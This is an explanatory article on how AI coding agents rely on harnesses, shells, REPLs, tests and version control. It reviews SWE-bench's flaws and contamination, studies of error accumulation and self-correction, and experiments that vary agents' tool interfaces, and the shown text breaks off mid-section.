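# How AI coding agents depend on version control, command lines and REPLs, and what happens without them

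## Coding agents and the tools they use

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to do software work. Given a request such as "fix the crash on the login page", it finds the relevant files, changes them, runs the result and continues until it has something to report. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two well-known examples. These agents mostly work with tools that programmers built for themselves, such as command lines, interpreters, compilers, test suites and version control. Many of these tools were built decades before language models could write code. Many writers hold that they keep a language model tied to reality. Whether those writers are right depends on what each tool does for an agent and how well agents work without it.

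### Model, harness and agent

The language model at the centre of a coding agent only takes in text and puts out text. The programmer Simon Willison explains in *How coding agents work* that the model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the surrounding software has to replay the whole conversation each time. The model can write a command that deletes a file, but the file isn't deleted until another program runs the command.

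The program that runs tools for the model is called the harness. At the start of a session, it gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which is a short structured request containing the tool's name and the argument values. "The model never runs anything on its own," according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. The harness reads the request, carries it out and returns the result to the model as text, called the observation.

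The harness usually checks a model's tool call before running it. *Components of A Coding Agent*, by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, lists checks it can make: whether the tool exists, whether the arguments are valid, whether the user has to approve, and whether the file is inside the project. If the call is rejected, the model gets a rejection message instead of a result. According to Anthropic, its models then typically try another approach or report that they could not proceed.

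An agent is a model and a harness working in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes OpenAI's version. The harness sends the model a prompt, and the model responds with either a tool call or a message for the user. After a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the call and its output to the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back. A message without a tool call ends the loop. One request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and each one adds to the context, which is the text the model receives each time. A model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, so the harness eventually replaces the older part with a summary. Willison estimates that a simple loop takes a few dozen lines of code, though a good one takes much more work.

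Models also practice with particular tools during training. Anthropic trained its models on thousands of successful runs with its own shell and file-editing tools, and finds that they call these more reliably than custom tools that do the same job. An agent's skill with a shell therefore comes partly from training with that shell, which matters for any experiment that removes it.

### The programmers' tools

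In an example from *Coding agent fundamentals*, a set of teaching slides from the University of Texas at Austin, a user asks Codex to fix the handling of empty searches and run the relevant checks. For this single request, the operating system starts six processes for the agent: a text search, two test runs, a comparison of file versions, a linter and a type checker.

All six start from a shell, or command line, which is a text interface for starting programs, combining them and reading their output. When a program finishes, it returns an exit code, a small whole number that is 0 for success and, by convention, anything else for failure. A REPL (read-evaluate-print loop) is an interpreter that runs one piece of code, prints the result and waits for the next piece, keeping all variables in memory.

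Other tools check code. A compiler translates source code into a form a machine can run, and rejects code that breaks the rules of the language. A type checker reads code without running it and reports places where the wrong kind of value could turn up, such as text where the program needs a number. A linter flags suspicious or untidy patterns, such as an unused variable. A test suite is a collection of small programs that call the code with known inputs and compare the results with the expected ones.

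Version control, which today usually means Git, keeps a project's history. A commit is a saved state of the project with a message attached. A diff lists the lines that changed between two states. A branch is a separate series of commits where someone can try a change without affecting the main version.

Shells, REPLs and Git were designed for people, not AI agents. Louis Pouzin wrote a program for running stored lists of commands at MIT around 1963 and coined the word "shell". Glenda Schroeder, also at MIT, implemented the first shell in 1965, and Ken Thompson wrote the first Unix shell in 1971. People used these early shells through terminals connected to one large shared computer. The REPL goes back to L Peter Deutsch, who as a teenager in the early 1960s built a version of Lisp for the PDP-1 computer that let a programmer type an expression and see its value at once. Linus Torvalds wrote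 Git in April 2005 for the developers of the Linux kernel, who had just lost free use of BitKeeper, the commercial version control system they had relied on.

### One bug fix, step by step

Suppose a shop's software crashes when it imports prices above a thousand dollars, such as $1,299.00. A colleague has already added a test that reproduces the crash. The user asks the agent to fix the function `parse_price` and commit the change. The code is invented, but the outputs follow the real tools' format.

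| Step | What the model writes | What the harness returns |
|---|---|---|
| Search | `grep -rn "def parse_price" .` | `./shop/prices.py:12:def parse_price(text):` |
| Read | `sed -n "12,13p" shop/prices.py` | `def parse_price(text):` and, below it, `return float(text.strip("$"))` |
| Edit | replace line 13 with `return float(text.strip("$").replace(",", ""))` | `shop/prices.py updated` |
| Test | `pytest -q tests/test_prices.py` | `ValueError: could not convert string to float: ' $1299.00'`, then `1 failed, 6 passed`, exit code 1 |
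| Edit | on line 13, change `strip("$")` to `strip(" $")` | `shop/prices.py updated` |
| Test | `pytest -q tests/test_prices.py` | `7 passed`, exit code 0 |
| Commit | `git commit -am "Parse prices with commas and spaces"` | `[main 3f9c2ab] Parse prices with commas and spaces`, then `1 file changed, 1 insertion(+), 1 deletion(-)` |

Both columns go into the context, so the model can use the whole table and the user's request when it writes its closing message.

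The first edit was sensible. The function removed the dollar sign but left the comma, so the edit removed the comma. But the price in the test begins with a space, which stops `strip("$")` from reaching the dollar sign, and the model couldn't have known about the space from the function alone. It learned this from the error message, and the second edit follows almost mechanically. Many runs begin with the tests instead. In Anthropic's own example, the agent runs the test suite, gets three failures, and only then opens a file.

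### What the tools contribute

The file editor and the shell let the agent *act*. Without them, it could only suggest the new line 13 in a chat window. Searches, file reads, diffs and printed output let it *observe* by adding facts about this project to its context. A REPL is especially useful for observing because the agent can stop halfway through a calculation and print a value.

Compilers, type checkers, linters and tests also return text, but this text shows whether the code passed a check, so the agent can use it to judge its work. How useful the result is depends on the check. A type checker would have accepted all three versions of `parse_price`, because each takes text and returns a number. Only the test could distinguish the broken versions from the repaired one.

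Agents need help remembering more than people do, because the model starts from nothing at each call and the harness replaces older material with summaries. Files on disk, commit messages and the variables in an open REPL all persist. Raschka's harness reads the current Git branch, uncommitted changes and recent commits before work starts, to give the model some context about work in progress.

The fifth contribution is *undoing*. Git can restore any state that somebody committed. Claude Code also saves a copy of each file just before the agent edits it, separately from Git, so that the edit can be reversed. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains that these copies cover only changes to files and cannot undo a deployment or a change to a remote database.

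One tool can appear under several of these headings. Git lets an agent observe, remember and undo, but it doesn't check whether the code works. A test suite is good for judging the code but can't restore an earlier version.

### SWE-bench, the common yardstick

Many experiments on coding agents use *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a set of 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers publish and maintain code. Each task starts from an issue (a bug report or feature request) that a human programmer resolved in a pull request (a proposed change to the code) that the project accepted. The researchers started with about 90,000 pull requests and kept those that resolved an issue, changed the project's tests, and had at least one test that failed before the human fix and passed after it.

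The agent gets the text of the issue and the codebase as it stood before the fix, but not the tests. The codebases average 438,000 lines of code. To grade the result, a program applies the agent's change and runs the "fail-to-pass" tests, which check the fix, and other tests that already passed before the fix and should still pass. If every test passes, the task counts as resolved. The resolve rate is the share of tasks resolved.

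In the original experiment, the models had no tools. The researchers picked files with a keyword search, pasted them into the prompt and asked for a finished change in a single response. Claude 2 resolved 1.96% of the tasks, and 4.8% when it received exactly the files that the human fix had touched. Later results depended heavily on the harness. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4's resolve rate on Lite, a 300-task subset, ranges from 2.7% with an early retrieval-based harness to 28.3% with a better one. A resolve rate therefore describes the model and harness together, and it is risky to treat it as a property of the model alone.

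OpenAI made the Verified subset because many of the original tasks were unfair. It had 93 software developers examine 1,699 tasks, with three independent reviews of each. The reviewers flagged 38.3% for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI dropped every task in which any reviewer saw a serious problem, 68.3% of the total, and chose 500 from the rest.

By February 2026 the best score on Verified had reached 80.9%, and OpenAI stopped using the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. The first is that unfair tasks had survived the screening. Engineers re-examined 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the issue never mentioned. In a task from the code checker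 pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so any solution that uses another name fails. Other tests checked for extra features. A task from the algebra library sympy describes one bug, but its tests cover three. The flawed tasks come to about 82, or 16% of the benchmark, not counting any flawed tasks that models do solve. The research group Epoch AI had earlier estimated the error rate at 5–10%.

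The other reason is contamination. The tasks and their solutions are public and had appeared in models' training data. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three leading models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task. All three could reproduce the human fix, or the exact wording of the description, for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID.

Tests can also accept incorrect solutions. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests for half of the 500 tasks and re-graded the 30 top-ranked agents' changes. About one in five changes that had counted as solutions now failed, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%. These results may overstate the problem somewhat, since extra tests can reject valid alternatives as well as catch mistakes, as Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Patch correctness in automated program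 repair*.

Contamination is probably the worst of these faults for experiments that give an agent a tool and then take it away. Unfair tests lower the score both with and without the tool, but a model that remembers the human fix can write it down without running anything. This makes running code look less useful than it would be on unfamiliar software.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of contamination. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes an automated audit that flagged 387 of that benchmark's 731 public tasks for engineers to revise, and about 30 tasks could not be fixed by editing the task alone. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels Verified "Flawed", but Epoch AI still runs it, giving the model a shell and file-editing tools and cutting off network access. It also deletes all Git history from after the date of the issue,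 because an agent could otherwise look up the human fix there.

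## The argument that outside feedback keeps a model tied to reality

Someone who wrote code with a chatbot in 2023 usually ran the program by hand, copied the error message into the chat and asked again. A coding agent runs the program and reads the errors itself. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Agentic Loops* (2026), an essay on a programmer's blog, treats this as the main difference between the two. The chatbot has to imagine what would happen if the code ran, while the agent "can ask reality directly". According to the essay, a smaller model with good feedback can even outperform a better model that only produces text. Willison (2025), in *Designing agentic loops*, emphasizes tests and thinks a good test suite greatly increases the value people get from coding agents.

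Spelled out in full, the argument has six premises:

1. A model's errors accumulate over a long task.
2. Self-review, in which a model checks its own work only by reading and reasoning, misses many of these errors, because the reviewer shares the author's mistaken beliefs.
3. The state of the machine determines what a tool returns, whatever the model expects.
4. The agent acts on what the tool returns.
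5. What the tool returns bears on what the user wants.
6. Nothing else would do the same job.

In the price-parsing example, rereading the first edit would probably not have revealed the space before the dollar sign, but the error message did. The agent would probably have missed the space if it had ignored the message or if the test had checked something else.

The evidence below concerns premises 1 to 3. Premises 4 to 6 come later because they involve how agents react to tool output, tests that miss the user's intention, and experiments that forbid execution. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also offers an account that rivals premise 6, crediting symbolic tools for what these agents achieve.

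### What "tied to reality" means here

The phrase can suggest the symbol grounding problem, a problem about meaning that the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described in 1990. A dictionary defines words using other words, so someone who knows none of them could look things up forever without learning what any word refers to. Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could mean something to the computer itself, and some philosophers ask the same question about language models.

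The argument about coding agents depends on a much weaker claim. An agent is tied to reality, in this sense, if facts about the machine reach it often enough to correct its wrong assumptions. An error message can do that whether or not the model understands what a price is. The message would still be useful if the model did understand, since programmers know what prices are and still write bugs and run tests to find them.

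The feedback also covers a rather narrow part of reality. A shell gives the agent access to files, programs and whatever services they can reach, but it doesn't show, for example, whether a shop's customers are happy.

### Three kinds of absence

If feedback helps agents this much, they should do worse without it. But a tool can be absent in three ways, and evidence about one may not apply to the others.

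*Absence at run time* means that a trained agent lacks a tool it normally has, because somebody disabled it or it broke. This is the easiest kind of absence to study, since a researcher can run the same model on the same tasks with and without the tool. However, the model has trained on shell sessions and test results, so it may be able to predict what a command would have printed, which would make the tool look less important than it is. The model may also keep trying to use the missing tool, which would make the tool look more important than it is.

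*Absence in a field* means that a kind of work has no equivalent of the tool. Slide design, for example, has no compiler to reject a bad slide. Comparing slide design with programming shows how well agents work without such a tool, but the two fields also differ in their training data and in how clearly people can define a good result.

*Absence in history* is the hypothetical case in which nobody ever built the tool. Models would have no records of its use to learn from and could not have practiced with it. Nobody can test this case directly, so any conclusion about it has to come from indirect evidence. People without Git would also presumably have built something else.

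### The arithmetic of long tasks

Suppose a task takes n steps, each step goes wrong with probability p, and any wrong step spoils the result. If the steps are independent, the task succeeds with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.02 and n = 100, this is about 13%.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to find how long a task a model can finish with a given chance of success. At an error rate of 2%, a model has an even chance of getting through about 34 steps. At 1%, it has the same chance of getting through about 69. Halving the error rate therefore roughly doubles the length of task the model can finish, so a small improvement per step can matter a lot over a hundred steps.

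If a check after every step catches a share d of the errors, and the agent repairs a share r of those, the remaining error rate is p(1 − dr).

| Check after each step | Errors left per step | Chance that all 100 steps are right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00% | 13% |
| Strong: d = 0.9, r = 0.9 | 0.38% | 68% |
| Weak: d = 0.3, r = 0.9 | 1.46% | 23% |
| Weak, and it also alters 5% of correct steps and breaks a fifth of those | 2.44% | 8% |

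The weak review in the last row removes 0.54 errors per hundred steps but adds 0.98 by changing correct steps. In general, if a review alters a share f of the correct steps and breaks a share b of the steps it alters, it helps only when pdr is greater than (1 − p)fb.

Such a review can do more harm to a better model, because more of its steps are already correct. With an error rate of 0.5% per step, a model would finish the 100 steps 61% of the time on its own and about 25% of the time with the review. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) gives a similar example for a puzzle about tracking shuffled objects, where a correction procedure would raise accuracy from 50% to 68.6% but lower it from 99% to 92.8%.

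One argument for tools is that a reliable test suite raises few false alarms, so the agent has no reason to change correct code that passes. A model asked to look for problems may well come up with one even when the code is correct.

The formula assumes that one error is fatal, that errors are independent, and that the error rate stays the same throughout. Real tasks can break any of these assumptions.

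### Do errors accumulate?

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. The two Amazon researchers cut the histories of 140 Python projects into 280 chains of 20 requests each and gave them to ten coding agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Each request started a new conversation, but the code carried over from the previous request. The agents could run programs and write tests. After each submission, the researchers ran hidden tests written by the projects' developers but did not tell the agent the results.

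The agents succeeded on about 95% of individual requests. But their final code passed every hidden test in only 51% of the chains, and they got through just 39% without a failure at any point.

The simple formula fits the second figure well. Between 3% and 6% of requests failed at each point in a chain. At those rates, 29% to 54% of 20-request chains should be flawless, and the measured range was 28% to 56%. The formula fits the first figure less well, because an agent sometimes repaired an earlier mistake while working on a later request. Such repairs were uncommon, with only 14% to 33% of failed tests ever fixed, depending on the model.

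Agents were also more likely to fail a request when earlier ones were still failing. GPT-6 Astra completed 94% of requests when everything they built on worked, 89% when one earlier request was still failing, 78% with two and 69% with three or more. Some of this drop occurs because difficult requests come in clusters. To account for that, Cuadron and Gupta gave agents the same requests starting from the developers' correct code, and the failure rate was 9 to 19 percentage points lower. Much of the drop must therefore come from the broken code itself.

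Unnoticed mistakes, rather than messy code, explain the result. When agents built on agent-written code that had passed the hidden tests, they did almost as well as on human code, with an average difference of one point.

The study covers only Python, and many of the projects are small. Language models wrote the request descriptions from the hidden tests, so some failures may reflect a poor description. The study also doesn't measure what happens without tools, since all ten agents could run code. The 3% to 6% is what remained after the agents had checked their work and found it acceptable.

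Sinha and colleagues isolated a different way that errors lead to more errors. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of several five-letter words, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right. But after 15 turns, even Qwen3-32B, the best model in the first experiment, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors.

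The researchers then rewrote the models' past answers to make a chosen share of them wrong. The more mistakes the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, even when the researchers scored only the latest addition. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They attribute it to the way language models learn to continue text with what is likely to come next, which after many errors is more errors. Larger models were more accurate than smaller ones after a long, correct history, but errors in the history still reduced their accuracy.

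Models that reason at length before answering did not show the effect. The accuracy of Qwen3's thinking versions held steady even when every previous answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest this is because these models were trained with reinforcement learning to reach correct results, and because the harness removed their earlier reasoning from the context, so they approached each turn afresh. Removing old turns from the context also helped the other models.

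This seems to conflict with the Amazon experiment, where some of the strongest models available did much worse after earlier mistakes, but the mistakes were in different places. In the adding task they were examples in the conversation, which a model could imitate or ignore. In the request chains every conversation was new, and the mistakes were in the code. Better reasoning can stop a model from imitating its past errors, but the model still has to build on a function that returns the wrong value. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes the same pattern in other kinds of work, such as when an agent leaves out a filter while preparing a table and every later calculation uses that table.

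Three more studies suggest how the rates shift during a run:

- *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) used language models to classify 6,967 mistakes in failed runs. In the first third of a run, 58% of mistakes were new, and the rest followed from earlier ones. In the last third, 39% were new.
- *AgentProcessBench* (2026) finds that models have more trouble locating the first error in a long run than in a short one. The share d of errors that a review catches may therefore fall just when more depends on it.
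- *When to Intervene?* (2026) points the other way. After an agent had recovered from one error, it also recovered from 76% of later errors of the same type, compared with 57% of later errors overall. For errors of a different type the figure was 48%.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) draws on many such results and treats (1 − p)ⁿ only as a baseline. It cites figures for SWE-agent, an early coding harness, in which GPT-4's edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after one failed attempt. The failed attempt itself may not have lowered the odds, since hard edits fail more often anyway. The paper proposes a model in which a run moves between a clean state and a contaminated one, with separate rates for making an error, recovering from it and failing because of it. In this model, the survival of a long run depends mainly on how often the agent detects an error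 and recovers.

So errors accumulate, often faster than the simple formula implies once a mistake goes unnoticed. Whether an agent needs outside help depends on how many of its errors it can notice by itself.

### Can a model find its own mistakes?

By 2023, several papers had reported that models gave better answers after criticizing and revising their first attempts. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that some of these gains arose because the experimenters had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. A model with a right answer therefore never had the chance to change it, which sets the false alarms described above to zero.

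Huang and colleagues tested whether models could correct their own answers without outside feedback. They gave GPT-4 a sample of 200 grade-school math problems, then asked it to review each answer and try again. Accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. When the researchers used the answer key to decide when the model should stop, accuracy rose to 97.5%. Without the key, GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge fell from 75.8% to 38.1% in one round. The researchers think the wrong options looked plausible enough that a request for review pushed the model toward one of them.

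They also tested a popular alternative in which several copies of a model debate the answer. On the math problems, debate using nine responses scored 83.0%. Taking the most common of nine separate answers, which used the same amount of computation, scored 88.2%.

In *CRITIC*, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) came closer to the comparison the argument needs by having models criticize and correct their own answers, first with a tool and then without it. On three sets of factual questions, ChatGPT's score rose by an average of 7.7 points when it could search the web and by 2.3 when it could not. For an older model, text-davinci-003, the gains were 5.6 points and roughly zero.

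The tool made less difference when the models solved math problems by writing short Python programs. ChatGPT's first programs solved 72.5% of one set of problems. Revising without an interpreter raised this to 77.0%, and revising with one raised it to 78.2%. The gain was probably small because the interpreter returned only an error message or a number. A program that adds where it should subtract runs without an error and prints a number that looks reasonable.

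Gou and colleagues saw their most dramatic result in reducing offensive text. They had ChatGPT continue each of 1,000 opening passages 25 times, and in 19% of cases at least one continuation was toxic. The figure fell to 4% when ChatGPT received scores from an automatic toxicity detector as feedback, and rose to 22% when it relied on self-criticism alone. The same detector also graded the final text, so the result shows that a model can follow a signal but leaves open whether human readers would have seen the same improvement.

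These experiments used models that are now several generations old, and later work gives a better idea of why they missed their own errors. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed the same error, such as answering 3 to "what is 1 + 1?", either at the start of the model's own reply or in the user's message. Models often corrected the error in the user's message but not in their own reply. Across 14 models without special training in reasoning, accuracy was on average 64.5% lower, in relative terms, when the error was their own.

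The models could evidently correct the error, since adding the single word "Wait" after it removed most of the gap. Tsui traces the problem to training data. In five common collections of example conversations, the typical example contained no words such as "wait" or "however", which often signal a change of course. In two collections of text from reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. When Tsui trained a model further on 5,306 examples of errors followed by corrections, the gap shrank by 76%.

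That looks like a bad habit that training could change, but planted errors are easier to catch than real ones. Tsui also presented models' own mistakes to them as somebody else's, and the models caught only 4% to 11%. Most of the time, the models missed the error wherever it appeared. Premise 2 would predict this, though the models may also have lacked the knowledge to answer.

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, found that newer models can improve their answers by reviewing them, at least on some tasks. They tested five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, without tools or outside hints. The gains were most reliable on a logic puzzle in which the model has to choose true or false for each variable so that a list of conditions holds. Solutions to this kind of puzzle are hard to find but easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy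 on it rose from 76% to 94%, and the model didn't change any correct answers to wrong ones.

On multiple-choice questions from a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the same model corrected about 20% of its wrong answers but changed 38% of its right answers to wrong ones. It had started with more wrong answers than right ones, so accuracy barely changed, from 35.0% to 34.5%. On an expert-level exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 16% of its wrong answers, changed 27% of its right answers to wrong ones and gained about one point overall. Stav and colleagues suggest that the strongest models gain little from a separate review partly because they already correct themselves while reasoning. None of the tasks involved writing code.

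A model can also correct an error without first detecting it. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) measured detection and correction separately on math problems with three older models. Claude 3 Haiku recognized only 10% of its wrong solutions as wrong, yet it corrected 29% when asked to check them, presumably by solving the problems again. The product dr in the arithmetic is therefore a simplification. The experiment included only solutions that were already wrong, so it doesn't show how many correct answers the same procedure would have spoiled.

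These results suggest, as a rough rule, that a model can often find a mistake when the context contains everything needed to recognize it, as in the logic puzzle, but cannot discover a missing fact by thinking harder. In the price example, the missing fact was the space, though a cautious model might have removed spaces just in case, as many programmers would.

### When agents review code

Cuadron and Gupta tested code review on real submissions from agents. They collected 109 wrong implementations from each of ten models, paired each with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model, and asked all ten models to accept or reject them. The reviewers did not know which model had written the code.

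None of the models could reliably separate good code from bad. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, but it still accepted 77% of the wrong implementations and rejected 8% of the correct ones. GPT-6 Astra was stricter, accepting only 40% of the wrong implementations, but it rejected 58% of the correct ones. If one implementation in twenty is wrong, only about one in seven of Opus 5.5's rejections would be justified.

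The test was hard because an agent had already accepted all the wrong implementations as finished, so the easy errors were gone. A review of first drafts would catch a larger share of the errors.

According to premise 2, self-review fails because of shared beliefs, and the results for the three GPT models in this experiment fit that explanation. Each accepted between 68% and 82% of its own wrong implementations, but only 37% to 52% of those by other models. They were also more likely to accept their own *correct* code, so they were generally more lenient toward work that matched their own reading of the request. The results for the other seven models fit less well. Opus 5.5 also favored its own work, but Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 accepted more than 90% of wrong code overall and showed no clear preference for their own, so shared beliefs can't be the main reason those two missed other models'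 mistakes.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that a model reviewing code will tend to miss the same mistakes as the model that wrote it. If an author and a reviewer each miss 30% of mistakes independently, only 9% get past both. If they miss the same ones, all 30% get through. Models from the same family are trained on similar data with similar goals, so their misses probably overlap. Using a different company's model as the reviewer should help, but the Amazon results suggest that it won't help much if that model accepts nearly everything or rejects correct and incorrect code alike.

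False alarms may do less harm than the arithmetic above assumed, though. Cuadron and Gupta told two GPT agents that some of their correct submissions had failed. In about 98% of cases, the code still worked after the agents tried to fix it. If a mistaken review breaks 2% of the correct steps it touches instead of 20%, the weak reviewer in the table brings success over 100 steps to about 21%, which is better than no review. Those agents could run their code while looking for the nonexistent fault, so the figure may not hold for a model that only rereads its work.

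### Where a tool's output comes from

Unlike a second opinion, a tool's output is determined by the code it runs. The error message in the price example contained a space because the test did, and it would have been the same however confidently the model had predicted that prices never begin with a space. Deleting the space from the test would have changed the message or made it disappear, whatever the model had predicted.

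Premise 3 is true almost by design for shells, interpreters and compilers. The exceptions are mostly practical. A harness may shorten a long output and lose the important line. A program may still be running an old version of the code, so its output accurately reflects a state that the agent has already changed. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Agentic Loops* warns that hidden and outdated state may lead an agent to act confidently on information that no longer applies.

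A more serious qualification is that the agent chooses the command and often writes the test, even though the machine determines the output. If the agent has misunderstood the request, it can write the wrong code and then a test that expects the wrong result. The test passes, so the agent doesn't discover its mistake.

Agents that can run code often seem to run the wrong checks. The agents in the Amazon experiment submitted their work once their own tests passed, but passing those tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake. In 94% to 98% of reviews, the reviewers wrote tests that ran and exercised the code, but they did no better in those reviews than overall. In a smaller experiment, four models wrote test suites from the request alone, and only 30% to 56% of the suites accepted the developers' correct solution.

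Outside feedback clearly helped. After a failed request, Cuadron and Gupta told the agent only that verification had failed and allowed it one attempt at repair. Agents told this fixed between 28% and 60% of the newly failing tests, while agents that weren't told fixed between 8% and 30% during the next request. Chain completion rose from 51% to 59% on average with the feedback, although the repairs also broke some tests that had been passing.

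The gain could have come from the extra attempt alone, so the researchers also let agents start again on the same code without the message. That didn't help. Naming the failing tests gave agents more specific information, and doing so once helped about as much as three rounds of the bare message. Two models that received the bare message up to eight times still left more than 40% of their mistakes uncorrected.

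The outside check also has to be correct. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, asked models to judge whether coding agents' changes resolved the issues they were meant to fix. When given well-organized evidence that nobody had checked, the models caught more faulty changes but also rejected more good ones. When the evidence came from running the official tests, five of six models improved on both counts, and two judged all 122 changes correctly. The official tests also defined which changes counted as correct, so these two models had to do little more than read the results properly. Such tests aren't available in everyday work, and Willison argued in 2025 that a skilled person still has to review what the agent did and usually finds that it hasn't fully solved the problem.

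## How agents use the command line and the REPL

Most of the outside feedback a coding agent gets comes through a command line or a REPL. Researchers have added special editors and search commands to this interface, removed everything except a shell, or replaced all the tools with one interpreter. In 2024, the choice of interface could raise an agent's resolve rate by more than half. With newer models, it mostly affects the cost of a run, except when the input is too long for the model to read.

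### Why a text shell suits a language model

Shells and language models both take in and produce text, so the harness has nothing to translate between them. Graphical programs need someone to look at a screen and click. Some terminal programs are awkward too, such as the text editor Vim, which takes over the whole window and redraws it as the user types. Panchekha, who was using Claude Opus 4.5, reported in *Agent Harnesses are Just Shells* that models could not use such programs, so harnesses offered file editing as a separate tool.

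A shell also lets small programs work together. In this command, each vertical bar passes the output of one program to the next:

```
grep -rhoE "parse_[a-z]+" shop | sort | uniq -c | sort -rn
```

The command finds every name beginning with `parse_` in the shop's code, counts how often each appears and lists the most common first. Nobody had to build a tool to do this, and the model receives a short list instead of every file.

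When a command fails, the exit code shows that it failed and the error message often shows why. If the model misspells an option, many programs print the bad option and a hint to try `--help`, which lists the correct ones. The model therefore doesn't have to remember every option, and the harness doesn't have to describe hundreds of programs in the prompt.

These advantages extend beyond programming. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) found that agents doing office work scored higher with Bash, the usual shell on Linux, than with special-purpose tools alone. When agents had both, they used the shell less, but the shell commands they still ran were no more reliable.

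### What a REPL adds

A program started from a shell normally loses its variables when it ends, but each new line in a REPL can build on earlier results. If a data set takes four minutes to load, an agent using a REPL can load it once and then ask twenty questions about it. *Interactive and Expressive Code-Augmented Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) points out that a model can also correct a mistake with one more statement instead of rewriting the whole program.

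A REPL also makes it cheap to check a single fact. Suppose the shop's software has to read order times such as `2026-03-01T09:00:00Z`, where the Z stands for Coordinated Universal Time. Python has a function that looks right for this, `datetime.fromisoformat`, but it only accepts the Z from Python 3.11 onward. The model may know that and still not know which version this project uses. Three lines settle it:

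```
>>> from datetime import datetime
>>> stamp = "2026-03-01T09:00:00Z"
>>> datetime.fromisoformat(stamp)
ValueError: Invalid isoformat string: '2026-03-01T09:00:00Z'
```

This project evidently runs an older Python. The variable `stamp` is still in memory, so the agent can try a remedy in one more line:

```
>>> datetime.fromisoformat(stamp.replace("Z", "+00:00"))
datetime.datetime(2026, 3, 1, 9, 0, tzinfo=datetime.timezone.utc)
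```

Without the probe, the agent might have written the whole import function before finding the problem. If none of its tests used a time ending in Z, it might not have found the problem at all.

### Special tools or a plain shell?

Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, argued that models need an interface designed for them, much as programmers benefit from a good code editor. They started with a Linux shell and added commands for searching, for viewing a file 100 lines at a time and for replacing a range of lines. GPT-4 Turbo resolved 18.0% of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite with these commands, compared with 11.0% using only the shell. The paper emphasizes a larger gain of 10.7 points, measured against a shell-only agent that, unlike SWE-agent, had not seen a worked demonstration.

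The researchers then changed one part of the interface at a time:

| Interface | Resolve rate |
|---|---|
| Full SWE-agent interface | 18.0% |
| Editor without a syntax check | 15.0% |
| No special editor | 10.3% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| Search that shows one match at a time | 12.0% |
| File viewer that shows 30 lines | 14.3% |
| File viewer that shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| All earlier output kept in the context | 15.0% |

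Each percentage point is only three tasks, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. Removing the editor reduced performance the most. The agent then had to rewrite entire files or use `sed`, a program that edits text by pattern. `sed` prints nothing when it changes a file, and it also prints nothing when no line matches the pattern. SWE-agent's editor shows the new text after each edit and rejects edits that introduce a syntax error.

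The agent did worse with a search tool that showed one match at a time, as many code editors do, than with no special search tool. It tended to step through every match, where a person would skip most of them, and this used up its budget and context.

A year later, the same team removed nearly all of this. The agent in mini-SWE-agent is about 100 lines of Python, has no tool except Bash and scores over 74% on SWE-bench Verified. Its developers write that much of the special interface became unnecessary as models improved. The 74% isn't directly comparable with the 18%, since Verified is a different set of tasks and models have seen some of the solutions. Still, an agent that badly needed a special editor probably couldn't score that high. A likely reason for the change is that models now practice in working shells during training.

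mini-SWE-agent doesn't keep a session open either. It runs every command as a separate process, so even a change of directory is forgotten by the next command unless the model repeats it. That does little harm when fixing bugs, because the edited files stay on disk. It would matter more for the four-minute data set.

### Restricting an agent to one tool

By 2026, developers had three conflicting pieces of advice: build special tools, use only Bash, or let the model do everything by writing code. Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) compared all three in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, using the same harnesses, models and prompts.

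One study tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5. Each agent worked with its default tools, with a shell but no file editor, or with a single tool called `execute_code`, which runs Python and Bash code in a REPL that keeps its state.

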